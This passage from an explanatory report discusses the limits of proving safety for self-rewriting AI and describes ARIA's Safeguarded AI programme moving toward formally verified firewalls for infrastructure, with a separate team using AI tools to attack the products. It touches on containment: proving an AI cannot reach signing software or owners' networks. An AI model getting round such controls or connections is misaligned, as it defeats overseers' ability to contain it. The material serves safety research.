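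A more theoretical objection concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. This limits proofs about the AI more than proofs about its surroundings. The central condition covers every permitted policy, so the AI can rewrite itself without invalidating the proof as long as its controls and connections stay the same. A new valve or network link would require a new proof.

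### ARIA's move towards cybersecurity

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the most likely place for someone to try a specification like this on a physical plant, but it has changed direction. By November 2025 it had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, and Dalrymple told ARIA that his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. The firewall would protect power grids, water systems and other infrastructure whose connections once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

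The programme later cancelled a planned second round of funding for AI in physical systems, although projects from the first round could finish. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, now concentrates the demonstrations on cybersecurity. The programme gave the reason as the speed of AI progress, which had ended the hope that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

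ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build secure products, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. A separate team will use AI tools to attack those products, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, which gave 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off for proposals.

For the chimney, this work could help prove that the AI can't reach the signing software or the owners' networks. It won't show whether clean air can get into A's probe. The revised plan still lists industrial process control and water treatment as possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.
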